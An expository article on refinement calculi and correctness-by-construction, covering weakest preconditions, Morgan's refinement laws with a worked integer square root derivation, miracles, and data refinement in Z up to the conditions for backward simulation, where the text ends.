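# Refinement Calculi and Correctness-by-Construction Methods

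## Programs, specifications and proofs built together

Refinement is a way of developing software by turning a *specification* into working code through small steps, each with a proof that the new version keeps every guarantee of the old one. The specification states precisely what result the program must produce and under what conditions, but leaves open how to produce it. *Correctness by construction* is the wider practice of developing a program and its proof together, so that programmers justify each step before taking the next. A *refinement calculus* is a set of laws for making refinement steps, much as algebra has laws for rearranging equations.

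Confidence in most software comes from testing instead. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Tony Hoare (1969) described how programmers try a program in particular cases, change it where the results are wrong, and after a reasonably wide variety of cases come to believe that it will always work. By his estimate, this often took more than half the time of a project. A proof covers all inputs at once, including those nobody thought to test. But it shows only that the program meets its specification and, as Hoare noted, it depends on the compiler and hardware behaving as the proof assumes.

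### States and conditions

Lampson (2023) treats any computer system as a state machine, which is in some state at each moment and moves from one state to the next through actions. The state of a small program is the current value of every variable. The program x := x + 1 (read ":=" as "becomes") takes the state x = 4 to the state x = 5. A condition such as x > 5 is true in some states and false in others.

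Two conditions are enough to specify a simple program. The *precondition* is what one may assume before it runs, and the *postcondition* is what must hold when it ends. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables ranging over whole numbers from zero up:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y; q := 1 + q
```

The postcondition is x = r + y·q and r < y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder. For x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, and q ends at 3. Hoare wrote "true" as the precondition, meaning no condition.

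If y is 0, the loop subtracts zero forever. Hoare's theorem still holds, because in his notation the postcondition must hold only if the program ends, and he pointed out that his rules give no basis for proving that it does. Computer scientists call this conditional guarantee *partial correctness*. *Total correctness* also guarantees that the program ends, which here requires the precondition y > 0.

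### The weakest precondition

Edsger Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) included termination in the definition of the *weakest precondition*, wp(S, R). For a program S and a postcondition R, this is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees S will terminate in a state satisfying R. For example, starting x := x + 1 with x > 100 guarantees x > 5 afterwards, but the weakest precondition is x > 4.

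For an assignment the calculation is a substitution. To find wp(x := E, R), take R and write E wherever x occurs, because whatever must be true of x afterwards must be true of E beforehand. So

wp(x := x + 1, x > 5) = (x + 1 > 5) = (x > 4).

For two statements in a row, one works backwards from the end, without running the program or choosing test values: wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)). Suppose x := 2·x follows the assignment above, x := x + 1, and the desired result is x > 10. Then x > 5 must hold before the doubling, which happens exactly when x > 4 at the start.

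Dijkstra's paper also introduced a notation for choice. This program sets m to the larger of x and y:

```
if x ≥ y → m := x
[] y ≥ x → m := y
fi
```

The condition in front of each arrow is a *guard*, which must be true for the machine to take that branch. If no guard is true, the program aborts. If x equals y, both guards are true and the machine may take either branch. Leaving this choice open is called *nondeterminism*. Here the choice doesn't affect the result, but it can in another of Dijkstra's examples, which finds a position where a function reaches its maximum. When several positions tie, any of them is an acceptable answer.

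The weakest precondition of such a statement requires that at least one guard be true and that every branch with a true guard lead to R, since the programmer cannot rely on which one is chosen. Dijkstra admitted to "considerable mental resistance" before he took nondeterministic programs seriously, because on the hardware he knew, unrepeatable behaviour was a strong sign of a broken machine. He also wrote that he could never have found the calculus without overcoming that resistance.

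### Loops

Loops are harder because the number of iterations is generally not known in advance. Under Dijkstra's definition, wp for a loop holds exactly when, for some number k, the loop ends within k iterations with R true. Written out, this condition is an infinitely long "or", so Ralph-Johan Back's *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements* (1980) adopted a logic that allows infinitely long formulas. In practice, people avoid the problem by using an invariant and a variant.

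An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. In the division program it is x = r + y·q. It holds at first because r = x and q = 0, and each iteration preserves it by subtracting y from r and adding 1 to q, which leaves the sum unchanged. When the loop stops, its guard y ≤ r is false, so r < y. The postcondition is the invariant together with r < y.

A *variant* is a whole number that decreases with every iteration of a loop and cannot decrease forever. Here r is a variant if y > 0. Each iteration subtracts y from r, and r never goes below zero because the loop subtracts only when y ≤ r. Trying to prove termination therefore shows that the precondition y > 0 is missing.

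*Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the use of assertions and termination arguments to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing checked a factorial routine. Turing proposed that the programmer supply definite assertions for someone else to check one by one, along with a quantity that decreases continually and reaches zero when the machine stops. In 1967, Robert Floyd turned assertions into a fully formal method for flowcharts, which Hoare then adapted to program text.

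### Proof obligations and provers

Given the invariant and the variant, proving the division program correct means proving four formulas. No statement changes y, so all four proofs can assume y > 0.

- **Start:** x = x + y·0.
- **Each turn:** if x = r + y·q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q).
- **End:** if x = r + y·q and y ≤ r is false, then x = r + y·q and r < y.
- **Termination:** if y > 0 and y ≤ r, then 0 ≤ r − y < r.

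These are *proof obligations*, formulas that must be proved, or *discharged*, for a step to count as correct. None of the four contains a loop or an assignment, so proving them takes only school arithmetic. Today a tool usually generates the obligations by the substitutions described above. Hoare wrote out his proof of this program by hand and called it "excessively tedious". It had twelve numbered lines and did not cover termination.

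An *automatic prover* searches for a proof of a formula without human help. It can prove many easy obligations, but no algorithm can decide every formula about whole numbers with addition and multiplication, so it runs under a time limit and sometimes fails to prove a true formula. The remaining obligations go to an *interactive prover*, where a person supplies the idea, such as a split into cases or an intermediate lemma, and the software fills in routine steps and checks every inference. In *Meanings as programs*, Meyer and Weber (2025) used the interactive prover Isabelle/HOL to check every theorem of a small theory in which specifications and programs are the same kind of mathematical object.

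When a proof obligation stays open, someone has to work out why. The program or the specification may be wrong, or the formula may be true but too hard for the prover. Quite often the invariant is too weak. For example, if the division proof used the invariant r ≤ x, which is true, the obligation for the end of the loop would fail even though the program is correct.

### Letting the proof guide the program

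Hoare's division example is a case of *verification after the fact*, because the program existed before its proof. Dijkstra (1968), in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness*, proposed instead to start from the required behaviour and derive a program that has it.

Dijkstra's example has two processes running side by side at unknown speeds. A producer puts portions of information into a buffer and a consumer takes them out, but the consumer must never take from an empty buffer. Dijkstra introduced a variable n for the number of portions in the buffer, so the requirement becomes the invariant n ≥ 0. Adding a portion performs n := n + 1, which always preserves the invariant, while removing one performs n := n − 1, which preserves it only if n ≥ 1 beforehand. The condition for letting the consumer proceed, n ≥ 1, is therefore calculated from the invariant.

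Dijkstra applied the same reasoning to a second variable, "hungry", which is true when the consumer is ready to take a portion. He did this to save processor time, since the consumer could otherwise have tested n repeatedly until a portion arrived. The situation to resolve at once is n ≥ 1 and hungry. Only a delivery by the producer or the consumer's becoming ready can bring it about, so he attached the check to those two actions.

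Dijkstra argued for this order of work on practical grounds. Someone who receives the finished program and wants to confirm that n counts the portions has to read all of it to be sure that no stray statement changes n. The programmer already knows this, having written the statements that change n in order to keep the count. Dijkstra also reported that his group had constructed a whole multiprogramming system (one that runs several programs at once) in this way, and that with some practice the derivations took a page or less. This is the builders' own account, and the paper gives no error counts to check it against.

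Dijkstra's 1975 paper applies the idea to a loop that computes the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two positive numbers X and Y. He first chose the invariant, that x and y are positive and gcd(x, y) = gcd(X, Y), and the variant x + y. Since gcd(x − y, y) = gcd(x, y), the assignment x := x − y is a candidate for the body. Its weakest precondition for the invariant also requires x − y > 0, so the guard must be x > y.

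A loop with this one branch never does anything wrong, but it can stop too early, with x still smaller than y. The failed attempt shows what is missing, namely the mirror image. With x starting at X and y at Y, the finished loop is:

```
do y > x → y := y − x
[] x > y → x := x − y
od
```

The construct do … od repeats as long as some guard is true. This loop stops only when x = y, and the gcd of a number with itself is that number. The program goes from 12 and 18 to 12 and 6, then to 6 and 6.

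Dijkstra wanted to know which parts of programming are routine and which need invention. In this example, deriving the guards is routine, but finding the invariant and variant takes invention. In both papers he denied that "deriving" a program meant an automatic process, and in 1975 he added that he was not suggesting all programs should be developed this way. Which way of working costs less on real systems is an empirical question, discussed later.

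### From specification to code

Refinement extends this from single loops to whole developments. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, let a specification stand in the program text as if it were a statement, at the very spot where its code will go. Every intermediate version is then a program, though a computer can run only some of them. One of their examples searches an array a, with positions 0 to N − 1, for a value v that is known to occur in it:

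1. Set i to a position where a[i] = v.
2. Set i so that v occurs at i or later. Then, as long as a[i] ≠ v, increase i and keep that true.
3. i := 0; do a[i] ≠ v → i := i + 1 od

The middle version mixes code and specification, and it already has its invariant (v occurs at i or later) and its variant (N − i). If v occurs at positions 3 and 7, the specification allows either answer, but the final code always returns 3. The development has removed some of the choice the specification left open, but anyone who relied only on the specification still gets an answer it allows.

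S ⊑ T means that T can replace S while preserving every guarantee of S; the exact definition uses weakest preconditions. A development is a chain S₀ ⊑ S₁ ⊑ … ⊑ Sₙ from specification to code, and because the relation is transitive, S₀ ⊑ Sₙ follows with no further proof. Back developed proof rules for the relation because he saw that many real steps, such as changing a data structure, are too intricate to judge by eye. He also made clear, in *On the notion of correct refinement of programs*, that refinement depends on which criterion of correctness is used, so the chain does not guarantee that properties outside that criterion are preserved.

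### The lineage of the methods

Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth developed *stepwise refinement* around 1970 as a way to design programs by splitting tasks into subtasks and data into data structures, one decision at a time, with an informal justification for each. Hoare's *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* (1972) dealt with how to prove that stored data correctly represents the abstract values a programmer has in mind. Back (1978), in his Helsinki thesis, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development*, gave refinement a formal basis by extending Dijkstra's language with specifications. In the 1980s Carroll Morgan at Oxford and Joseph Morris, in *A theoretical basis for stepwise refinement and the programming calculus*, developed their own calculi, which Morgan and colleagues describe as strongly related to Back's but not identical. Jean-Raymond Abrial's work went from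 Z, a specification notation based on set theory, to the B method, which takes specifications down to code, and then to Event-B, which models whole systems including their surroundings. Meyer and Weber recall that Abrial presented his book on B as assigning programs to meanings, the reverse of Floyd's founding paper, "Assigning Meanings to Programs". Leslie Lamport came to refinement separately, through concurrent systems, where many components act at once and may be meant to run forever. In his language TLA+, a specification describes the allowed sequences of states, and a detailed design refines it if, under a suitable mapping, every sequence the design can produce is allowed.

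## Deriving a program with refinement laws

So far, S ⊑ T has meant that T can replace S without breaking any guarantee. Weakest preconditions make this exact:

S ⊑ T holds when, for every postcondition R, wp(S, R) implies wp(T, R).

So if S is sure to end with R true from some starting state, T must be sure to do so from that state too, whatever R is. Morgan and colleagues illustrate the definition with two small programs, in which div is division that drops the remainder:

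```
P:  if x is a multiple of 2 → x := x div 2
    [] x is a multiple of 3 → x := x div 3
    fi

Q:  if x is a multiple of 2 → x := x div 2
    [] x is not a multiple of 2 → x := x div 3
    fi
```

From x = 6, P may produce 3 or 2, while Q always produces 3. From x = 7, P aborts and Q produces 2. P ⊑ Q holds for the following reason. Suppose P is sure to reach R from some x. If x is even, halving it must lead to R, and Q halves it. If x is odd, it must be a multiple of 3, since otherwise P would abort, and both programs then divide it by 3. Q ⊑ P does not hold, because from 6 only Q guarantees x = 3. A refinement may therefore remove choices, and it may terminate where the original might not have. The definition ignores running time and does not guarantee that a refinement preserves secrecy or probabilities.

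The relation ⊑ is transitive, like implication, and also *monotonic*, meaning that if S ⊑ T, then replacing S with T inside a larger program refines the larger program. For the sequence S; U, this follows from the definition. The weakest precondition wp(S; U, R) equals wp(S, wp(U, R)), and wp(U, R) is itself a postcondition, so T guarantees it wherever S does. Morgan and colleagues prove the same for branches and loops. Norvell (2012), in *Advanced Computing Concepts for Engineering*, compares this to addition, where p ≤ q gives p + r ≤ q + r. Monotonicity lets two people refine two parts of a program separately and combine the results without a new proof.

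### Specifications as statements

Morgan's *specification statement* has the form w:[pre, post]. Here pre is the precondition, post is the postcondition, and w, the *frame*, lists the variables that may change. For example,

r:[n ≥ 0, r² ≤ n ∧ (r + 1)² > n]

means: assuming n is not negative, change only r, so that r² is at most n and (r + 1)² is more than n. (The sign ∧ stands for "and".) In other words, set r to the square root of n, rounded down.

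To compare such a statement with code, one needs its weakest precondition:

wp(w:[pre, post], R) = pre ∧ (∀w · post ⇒ R)

The first part is needed because the statement guarantees nothing, not even termination, unless pre holds. The second part requires that post imply R for all values of w, since the user cannot tell which of the permitted results will occur. The statement x:[true, x = y] has the same weakest precondition as the assignment x := y, so the two mean the same. Adding y to the frame gives x, y:[true, x = y], which may set x to y, set y to x, or give both some third value.

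With this definition, correctness is a case of refinement. Morgan and colleagues prove that a program P that changes only w meets the specification exactly when w:[pre, post] ⊑ P. They compare deriving a program to solving an equation. The solution x = (1 + √5)/2 implies x² − x − 1 = 0 and is itself an equation, but it gives the value of x explicitly. Similarly, code is a specification that a machine can execute directly.

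Morgan's *Programming from Specifications* describes each program as a contract between a client, who wants the program to do more in more situations, and a programmer, who wants more freedom and more assumptions. Refinement is judged from the client's point of view, so A ⊑ B means that B serves the client at least as well as A. For example, a watch that is water-resistant to a stated depth refines one that is only splash-proof.

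### The laws

A refinement law gives a pattern, a replacement for it, and a side condition. Once the law has been proved from weakest preconditions, a programmer who uses it has to prove only the side condition for the case at hand, which is the step's proof obligation. The following laws are slightly simplified from the collections of Morgan and colleagues. The notation post[w\E] means post with E in place of w.

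| Law | Replace | With | Provided that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken precondition | w:[pre, post] | w:[pre′, post] | pre ⇒ pre′ |
| Strengthen postcondition | w:[pre, post] | w:[pre, post′] | post′ ⇒ post |
| Assignment | w, x:[pre, post] | w := E | pre ⇒ post[w\E] |
| Sequence | w:[pre, post] | w:[pre, mid]; w:[mid, post] | (any mid will do) |
| Alternation | w:[pre, post] | if G → w:[pre ∧ G, post] [] H → w:[pre ∧ H, post] fi | pre ⇒ G ∨ H |
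| Iteration | w:[inv, inv ∧ ¬G] | do G → w:[inv ∧ G ∧ V = v, inv ∧ 0 ≤ V < v] od | V is whole-number-valued and v is a new name |
| Local variable | w:[pre, post] | var x; w, x:[pre, post] | x is a new name |

The assignment law, for example, has a short proof. Suppose that pre ⇒ post[w\E], and that wp(w, x:[pre, post], R) holds in some state. Then pre is true in that state, and post implies R for all values of w and x. Setting w to E and leaving x unchanged gives post[w\E] ⇒ R[w\E]. Since pre implies post[w\E], R[w\E] holds, which is wp(w := E, R).

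In the iteration law, inv is the invariant and V the variant. The *logical constant* v records the value of V at the start of each iteration so that the postcondition can require a smaller value. It is used only in the proof, not in the code. An earlier version of the laws let postconditions refer to a variable's initial value, written x₀. The sequence law then needed a side condition forbidding such references to the changing variables in mid and post, because after the split "initial" would refer to a later point in the execution.

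### An integer square root

Morgan and colleagues take their main example, the rounded-down square root, from Dijkstra. They start from a statement that contains √ and first remove the √, since the target language has no such operation. The derivation below starts after that step and uses shorter variable names. All variables are integers.

The idea is to trap the answer between a lower bound r and an upper bound q and then close the gap. Let Inv stand for

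0 ≤ r < q ∧ r² ≤ n ∧ q² > n.

The starting point is r:[n ≥ 0, r² ≤ n ∧ (r + 1)² > n].

1. *Local variable.* The name q is new, so it may join the frame: r, q:[n ≥ 0, r² ≤ n ∧ (r + 1)² > n].
2. *Strengthen postcondition.* The new statement is r, q:[n ≥ 0, Inv ∧ q = r + 1]. The obligation is that Inv ∧ q = r + 1 implies the old postcondition, which it does: write r + 1 for q in q² > n.
3. *Sequence*, with Inv as the middle condition. This gives r, q:[n ≥ 0, Inv] followed by r, q:[Inv, Inv ∧ q = r + 1].
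4. *Assignment.* The first part becomes r, q := 0, n + 1, which sets both variables at once. The obligation is that n ≥ 0 implies 0 ≤ 0 < n + 1, 0² ≤ n and (n + 1)² > n.
5. *Iteration*, with guard q ≠ r + 1 and variant q − r. The second part already has the right form, since q = r + 1 is the negation of the guard. It becomes a loop whose body is r, q:[Inv ∧ q ≠ r + 1 ∧ q − r = v, Inv ∧ 0 ≤ q − r < v].
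6. *Local variable.* A new variable m joins the frame of the body.
7. *Sequence*, with middle condition Inv ∧ r < m < q ∧ q − r = v. The body now has to choose some m strictly between the bounds, and then use it to narrow the gap.
8. *Assignment.* The choice is m := (r + q) div 2. The obligation is that r < (r + q) div 2 < q. From r < q and q ≠ r + 1 it follows that q is at least r + 2, so the midpoint lies strictly between them.
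9. *Alternation*, with guards m² ≤ n and m² > n. One of them is always true, as the law requires.
10. *Assignment*, once in each branch. If m² ≤ n, then r := m keeps Inv true, and because m > r the gap shrinks. If m² > n, then q := m does the same from the other side.

Putting the pieces together gives the program:

```
var q;
r, q := 0, n + 1;
do q ≠ r + 1 →
    var m;
    m := (r + q) div 2;
    if m² ≤ n → r := m
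    [] m² > n → q := m
    fi
od
```

For n = 10 it runs as follows:

| r | q | gap q − r | m | m² | next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 25 | q := 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | r := 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 | r := 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 16 | q := 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | – | – | stop |

The result is r = 3, and indeed 9 ≤ 10 < 16.

Checking the obligations exposes mistakes that are easy to make here. If the programmer starts q at n instead of n + 1, step 4 requires n² > n, which is false when n is 0 or 1. *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement* (Cai, Hou et al., 2024) reports much the same error in real-number square-root programs written by GPT-4 and Copilot. The programs started with N as the upper bound, but √N is larger than N when N is between 0 and 1.

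The refinement laws do not, however, rule out a poor choice of algorithm. Step 8 requires only some m between r and q, so m := r + 1 would also be valid. The program would still be correct, but for n = 1,000,000 the loop would run 1,001 times, whereas with halving it runs at most 20 times.

Morgan and colleagues want programmers to keep a record of the whole development, not just the finished code. The record should include the reason for each step and, in industry, the name of the person who took it. They expect programmers to continue making mistakes, and think that only a complete record allows reliable corrections.

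### Specifications that no program can meet

The notation allows the statement w:[true, false], which must terminate from every starting state in a state where false holds. Since false implies anything, the weakest precondition of this statement is true for every postcondition R, and so it refines every program. Morgan and colleagues call such a statement a *miracle*. No code can refine it, because a refinement P would need wp(P, false) to be true, and by what Dijkstra named the Law of the Excluded Miracle, wp(P, false) is false for every executable program P.

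Less extreme statements can be impossible too. For instance, r:[n ≥ 0, r² = n] has no answer when n is 3. The general test is

pre ⇒ (∃w · post),

meaning that whenever the precondition holds, some value of w satisfies the postcondition. A statement that passes is *feasible*. This one becomes feasible if its precondition also requires n to be a perfect square.

The laws can turn a feasible statement into an infeasible one. This happens in the square root example if the invariant omits 0 ≤ r < q. The iteration law still applies, because it has no side condition about the quality of the invariant. The precondition of the loop body now admits the state n = 10, r = 0, q = −5, where r² ≤ n and q² > n. The gap q − r is −5, and the body must change it to a number that is at least 0 and less than −5. The finished program would never reach that state, but the body must work in every state its precondition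 allows, so no code can implement it.

Morgan and colleagues chose to allow this. In the Vienna Development Method (VDM), which also develops programs from preconditions and postconditions, developers check that each specification can be implemented. Morgan's laws omit this check, which keeps their side conditions short. A bad step cannot lead to an incorrect program, since a miracle never becomes code, but the developer may spend a long time on a dead end before noticing. Morgan and colleagues compare miracles to negative numbers, which also stand for something impossible ("3 from 2 won't go") and make arithmetic simpler.

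Meyer and Weber cite Shaoying Liu's observation that Morgan's laws can refine a feasible operation into an infeasible one, and ask whether this is a feature or a bug. They also object that Morgan's textbook introduces its law for conditionals without arguing that it is sound. The 1988 papers answer both points fairly well, because they discuss miracles openly and prove the laws from weakest preconditions. Meyer and Weber's own theory also allows infeasible refinements, but does not count them as implementations. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when to check feasibility and what to call the result.

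Miracles can also be useful in the middle of a derivation. Suppose a program must compute z := f(c), where f is slow to compute but easy to check, and another variable y may already hold the answer. The developer can write one guarded command that copies y into z when y is right, and another that computes f(c) when y is wrong. Each command alone is a miracle, because it must never run when its guard is false. A choice between the two always has a branch that can run, so it is ordinary code.

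### Contracts and games

Back extended Dijkstra's language with specifications made up of a single condition, which did not allow miracles. Morris and Morgan independently chose to use a precondition and a postcondition. According to Morgan and colleagues, all three calculi use the same refinement relation.

*Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) rebuilt the subject on a broader foundation, treating a program as a *predicate transformer*, a function that takes a postcondition and returns the weakest precondition for it. Ordered by ⊑, these functions form a *lattice*, an order in which any two elements have a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. The program that always aborts is at the bottom, and the miracle w:[true, false] is at the top.

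The greatest lower bound of S and T is *demonic* choice, which guarantees R only if both S and T do. Choice in Dijkstra's guarded commands is demonic, so one has to assume that an opponent picks the branch. The least upper bound is *angelic* choice, which guarantees R if at least one of S and T does, because the branch is picked by someone who wants to reach R.

A small game illustrates both. A number x starts at 0. The opponent adds 1 or 2 to it, then the player adds 1 or 2, and the player wins if x ends at 3. The calculation works backwards from the end. Just before the player's move, the player can win if x + 1 = 3 *or* x + 2 = 3, so x must be 2 or 1. Before the opponent's move, x + 1 *and* x + 2 must both be 1 or 2, so x must be 0. The weakest precondition is therefore the set of positions from which the player can force a win.

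Back and von Wright read such statements as contracts between agents who each make their own choices. Specifications and programs are both special cases, and in an ordinary program one of the two agents has almost no choices to make. The wider theory also covers interactive programs, in which the user's choices may work towards the goal while the system's may work against it. *Duality in specification languages* shows that the language of choices and miracles can express every monotonic predicate transformer, meaning one for which an easier goal never needs a stricter starting condition.

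Every obligation in the square root derivation assumes that n stays the same while the loop runs, but in a concurrent program another thread could change it. Meinicke and Hayes (2024), in *Reasoning about distributive laws in a concurrent refinement algebra*, build on an approach by Cliff Jones that adds two conditions to a thread's specification. The *rely* condition limits the changes that the thread's environment may make, and the *guarantee* condition limits the changes that the thread itself may make. For threads to run together safely, the guarantee condition of each must imply the rely condition of every other.

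In this algebra, rely and guarantee conditions are both commands, and a rely command aborts if the environment breaks the assumption. Much of the paper proves that such commands distribute over sequences, so that imposing a guarantee on "first A, then B" equals imposing it on A and on B separately. Some earlier theories had this only as a refinement in one direction. The equality lets a developer move a guarantee from a whole program into its parts, or back again. The underlying algebra is formalised in the prover Isabelle/HOL.

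### Where the calculus gets hard

The obligations in the square-root derivation require only school algebra. The hard part was step 2, which introduced q and the invariant. We can use the law for strengthening a postcondition to check that the new condition is strong enough, but not to find it. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own version, which they present as a way for experienced programmers to record a development, not as a guide to finding one.

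Morgan drew a similar lesson from years of teaching undergraduates. He advises that beginners consult the list of laws but not be required to justify every line with it, because learning to use invariants is hard enough.

The derivation also used eleven applications of laws for a program of nine lines. Morgan and colleagues concede that the basic laws alone often lead to very long sequences of refinements, much like computing derivatives from first principles. Their remedy, as in calculus, is to collect stronger rules for common patterns. But a longer list gives more laws to choose from. The University of Southampton's *Refinement Laws* has nineteen, none of which specifies which law to apply next. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge call this choice the "art" of refinement and note that the same specification of sorting can lead to bubble sort or insertion sort, depending on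 the series of laws applied.

Software can do part of the work. In *A Refinement Calculus for Logic Programs*, Hayes, Colvin and colleagues adapted the method to languages such as Prolog and built a prototype tool. They report that the obligations are usually straightforward and that suitable tools can often discharge them automatically. In *Program Refinement using a Universal Law*, Marsh tried to avoid the choice among laws altogether. His system has a single general law instead of many, and a tool that works like a compiler instead of an interactive assistant, but he evaluated it only on simple examples. In 2024, Cai and colleagues still described refinement as largely manual, costly and laborious, so they used a language model to choose the laws.

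## Replacing abstract data by stored data

The square root derivation used only whole numbers, which computers store directly. Many specifications instead describe sets, sequences or functions, which are convenient to reason about but which a programmer must eventually store as arrays, lists or bits. Woodcock and Davies (1996), in *Using Z*, give the example of a manager that hands out numbered resources. Their first version keeps the numbers of the free resources in a set called *free*, and an allocation may return any of them. The second version always returns the lowest. The third replaces the set with an array of bits, one per resource, where 0 means free. An allocation finds the first 0, changes it to 1 and returns its position, or reports an error if every bit is 1.

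The step from the first version to the second is refinement as defined so far, but the step to the third is not, because S ⊑ T compares two programs on postconditions about the same variables. A postcondition about *free* has no meaning for a program whose only variable is an array of bits. *Data refinement* instead compares what a program using the data can observe. It groups the data and its operations into a *data type*, and the program can reach the data only through those operations. The array version refines the set version if every result that a program can get from the array version could also have come from the set version.

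Hoare's *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* showed how to prove such a replacement correct one operation at a time. He, Hoare and Sanders, in *Data Refinement Refined* (1986), summarise the method as an abstraction function and an invariant. The *abstraction function* maps each stored value to the abstract value it stands for. If positions are numbered from 0 and a 0 bit marks a free position, the bits 1, 0, 0, 1 stand for the set {1, 2}. Allocating position 1 changes the bits to 1, 1, 0, 1, which stand for {2}, the same set that results from removing 1 from {1, 2}. Hoare's method requires this agreement for every operation and every stored value that satisfies the invariant.

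The invariant rules out stored values that would lead to wrong results. If the manager keeps the free numbers in a list, the list 3, 5, 3 stands for the set {3, 5}. But after the manager hands out the first 3, the remaining list 5, 3 still shows resource 3 as free. The invariant must therefore require that the list has no repetitions, and every operation must preserve this property.

### Operations in Z

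The basic unit of a Z specification is the *schema*, a named box with declarations above the line and conditions below it. In Z, the first version of the allocation is:

```
┌─ Allocate ─────────────────
│ ΔResourceManager
│ r! : ℕ
├────────────────────────────
│ r! ∈ free
│ free′ = free \ {r!}
└────────────────────────────
```

Another schema, ResourceManager, declares *free* as a finite set of whole numbers. The sign Δ introduces two copies of that state, *free* before the operation and *free′* after it. The sign Ξ also introduces both copies but requires them to be equal. An exclamation mark denotes an output and a question mark an input. If *free* is {2, 5}, the schema allows the output to be 2, leaving {5}, or 5, leaving {2}.

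The schema does not state its precondition separately, so one calculates it from the schema's conditions. The precondition holds when some output and some state afterwards satisfy those conditions, which here means that *free* is not empty. Z's notation for this precondition is pre Allocate. As with Morgan's specification statements, an operation guarantees nothing outside its precondition.

The *schema calculus* builds large operations from small ones with logical connectives. Woodcock and Davies specify the opening of a file like this:

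Open = (Open0 ∧ Success) ∨ FileIsOpen ∨ FileDoesNotExist

Open0 describes the normal case, and Success adds a report that the operation succeeded. The other two schemas describe errors. The precondition of an "or" is the "or" of the preconditions, so one can check the cases separately: the file exists and is closed, it is already open, or it does not exist. These cover every possibility, so the complete operation has a defined effect in every state.

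### Forward simulation

Hoare's abstraction function maps each stored value to only one abstract value. He and colleagues replaced the function with a relation, so that a stored value can also represent several. The condition that defines this relation is the *gluing invariant*, or *retrieve relation* in Z. Let A and C be the abstract and concrete states, AI and CI their initialisations, AO and CO the abstract and concrete versions of an operation, and R the gluing invariant. R′ is R with all state variables primed. R is a *forward simulation* if the following conditions hold, the last two for every operation.

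1. **Initial states match.** Every initial concrete state corresponds to some initial abstract state: ∀C′ · CI ⇒ (∃A′ · AI ∧ R′).
2. **The concrete operation is available wherever the abstract one is:** ∀A, C · pre AO ∧ R ⇒ pre CO.
3. **Each concrete result matches an allowed abstract result:** ∀A, C, C′ · pre AO ∧ R ∧ CO ⇒ (∃A′ · AO ∧ R′).

Both versions of the operation must have the same inputs and outputs. The conditions deal with single steps, but they cover programs of any length. A concrete run starts in a state that has a corresponding abstract state, and the third condition ensures that there is a new corresponding state after each operation. These abstract states form an abstract run with the same outputs. Without such conditions, one would have to compare the two data types on every program that could use them. The B method expresses the same idea through weakest preconditions.

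### A mean from two numbers

Woodcock and Davies specify a small program that accepts readings and returns their mean. The abstract state is the sequence s of all readings so far. Entering a reading n appends it to s, and the mean is Σs / #s, where Σs is the sum of the readings and #s is their number. The concrete state has only two numbers, *sum* and *count*. Entering n adds n to *sum* and 1 to *count*, and the mean is *sum* / *count*. The gluing invariant is

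sum = Σs ∧ count = #s.

For the readings 4, 8 and 9, the two versions run as follows:

| Step | s | sum | count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ⟨⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| Enter 4 | ⟨4⟩ | 4 | 1 |
| Enter 8 | ⟨4, 8⟩ | 12 | 2 |
| Enter 9 | ⟨4, 8, 9⟩ | 21 | 3 |

Both then return 21 / 3 = 7. The proof for all readings takes five short checks.

- **Initial states.** The concrete version starts with *sum* = 0 and *count* = 0. The empty sequence is its partner, since its sum and length are both 0.
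- **Enter, availability.** Both versions accept a reading in every state.
- **Enter, result.** The new partner is s with n at the end. Its sum is Σs + n, which equals *sum* + n, and its length is #s + 1, which equals *count* + 1.
- **Mean, availability.** The abstract operation requires s to be non-empty. Then #s is not 0, so *count* is not 0 and the division is possible.
- **Mean, result.** The outputs *sum* / *count* and Σs / #s are equal by the gluing invariant. Neither operation changes its state, so the invariant still holds.

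(For the initial states, Woodcock and Davies print a second ⇒ where their own table of rules has ∧. That looks like a misprint, because the weaker formula holds for almost any design.)

They then turn the design into specification statements and a Pascal program, which reads numbers until the input ends and prints the mean. If the input is empty, the program calls the mean operation with *count* = 0. The data refinement is still correct, since it guarantees nothing outside the precondition, and the mistake is in the code that uses the data type.

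The example also shows why Hoare's function was too narrow. The concrete state (21, 3) represents both ⟨4, 8, 9⟩ and ⟨7, 7, 7⟩, so no function can recover the sequence. In VDM, which had adopted Hoare's method, such cases counted as a defect in the specification. Ideally, any two abstract values could be told apart by some series of operations, but no series of entries and means can distinguish these two sequences. He Jifeng and colleagues dropped this requirement, so a specification may keep the whole sequence simply because that makes the mean easier to define.

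However, whether *sum* and *count* are enough depends on the operations. Suppose users also want to undo the last reading. The resulting sum must be 12 for ⟨4, 8, 9⟩ and 14 for ⟨7, 7, 7⟩. Both sequences have the same concrete state, so no concrete operation can satisfy the third condition for both.

### A choice made at a different time

Some correct refinements have no forward simulation. Consider a machine that takes a coin and displays 0 or 1 when the user presses a button. The abstract version picks the bit when the user inserts the coin, so it has three states: idle, holding 0 and holding 1. The concrete version picks the bit only when the user presses the button, so it has two states, idle and ready. Users see the same behaviour from both versions, since a coin followed by a press always produces one of the two bits.

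A forward simulation would have to link the two idle states, because both machines start there. After the coin, the concrete machine is ready, and the third condition requires this state to have an abstract partner that the abstract machine can reach by accepting a coin. If the partner is "holding 0", the concrete machine may display 1, but the abstract machine can display only 0. The partner "holding 1" fails in the same way when the concrete machine displays 0, so no gluing invariant satisfies all the conditions.

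*Backward simulation* starts from the result and looks for an abstract state that could have led to it. Its conditions are:

1. Every abstract partner of an initial concrete state is initial: ∀A′, C′ · CI ∧ R′ ⇒ AI.
2. If all partners of a concrete state allow the operation, then so does the concrete state: ∀C · (∀A · R ⇒ pre AO) ⇒ pre CO.
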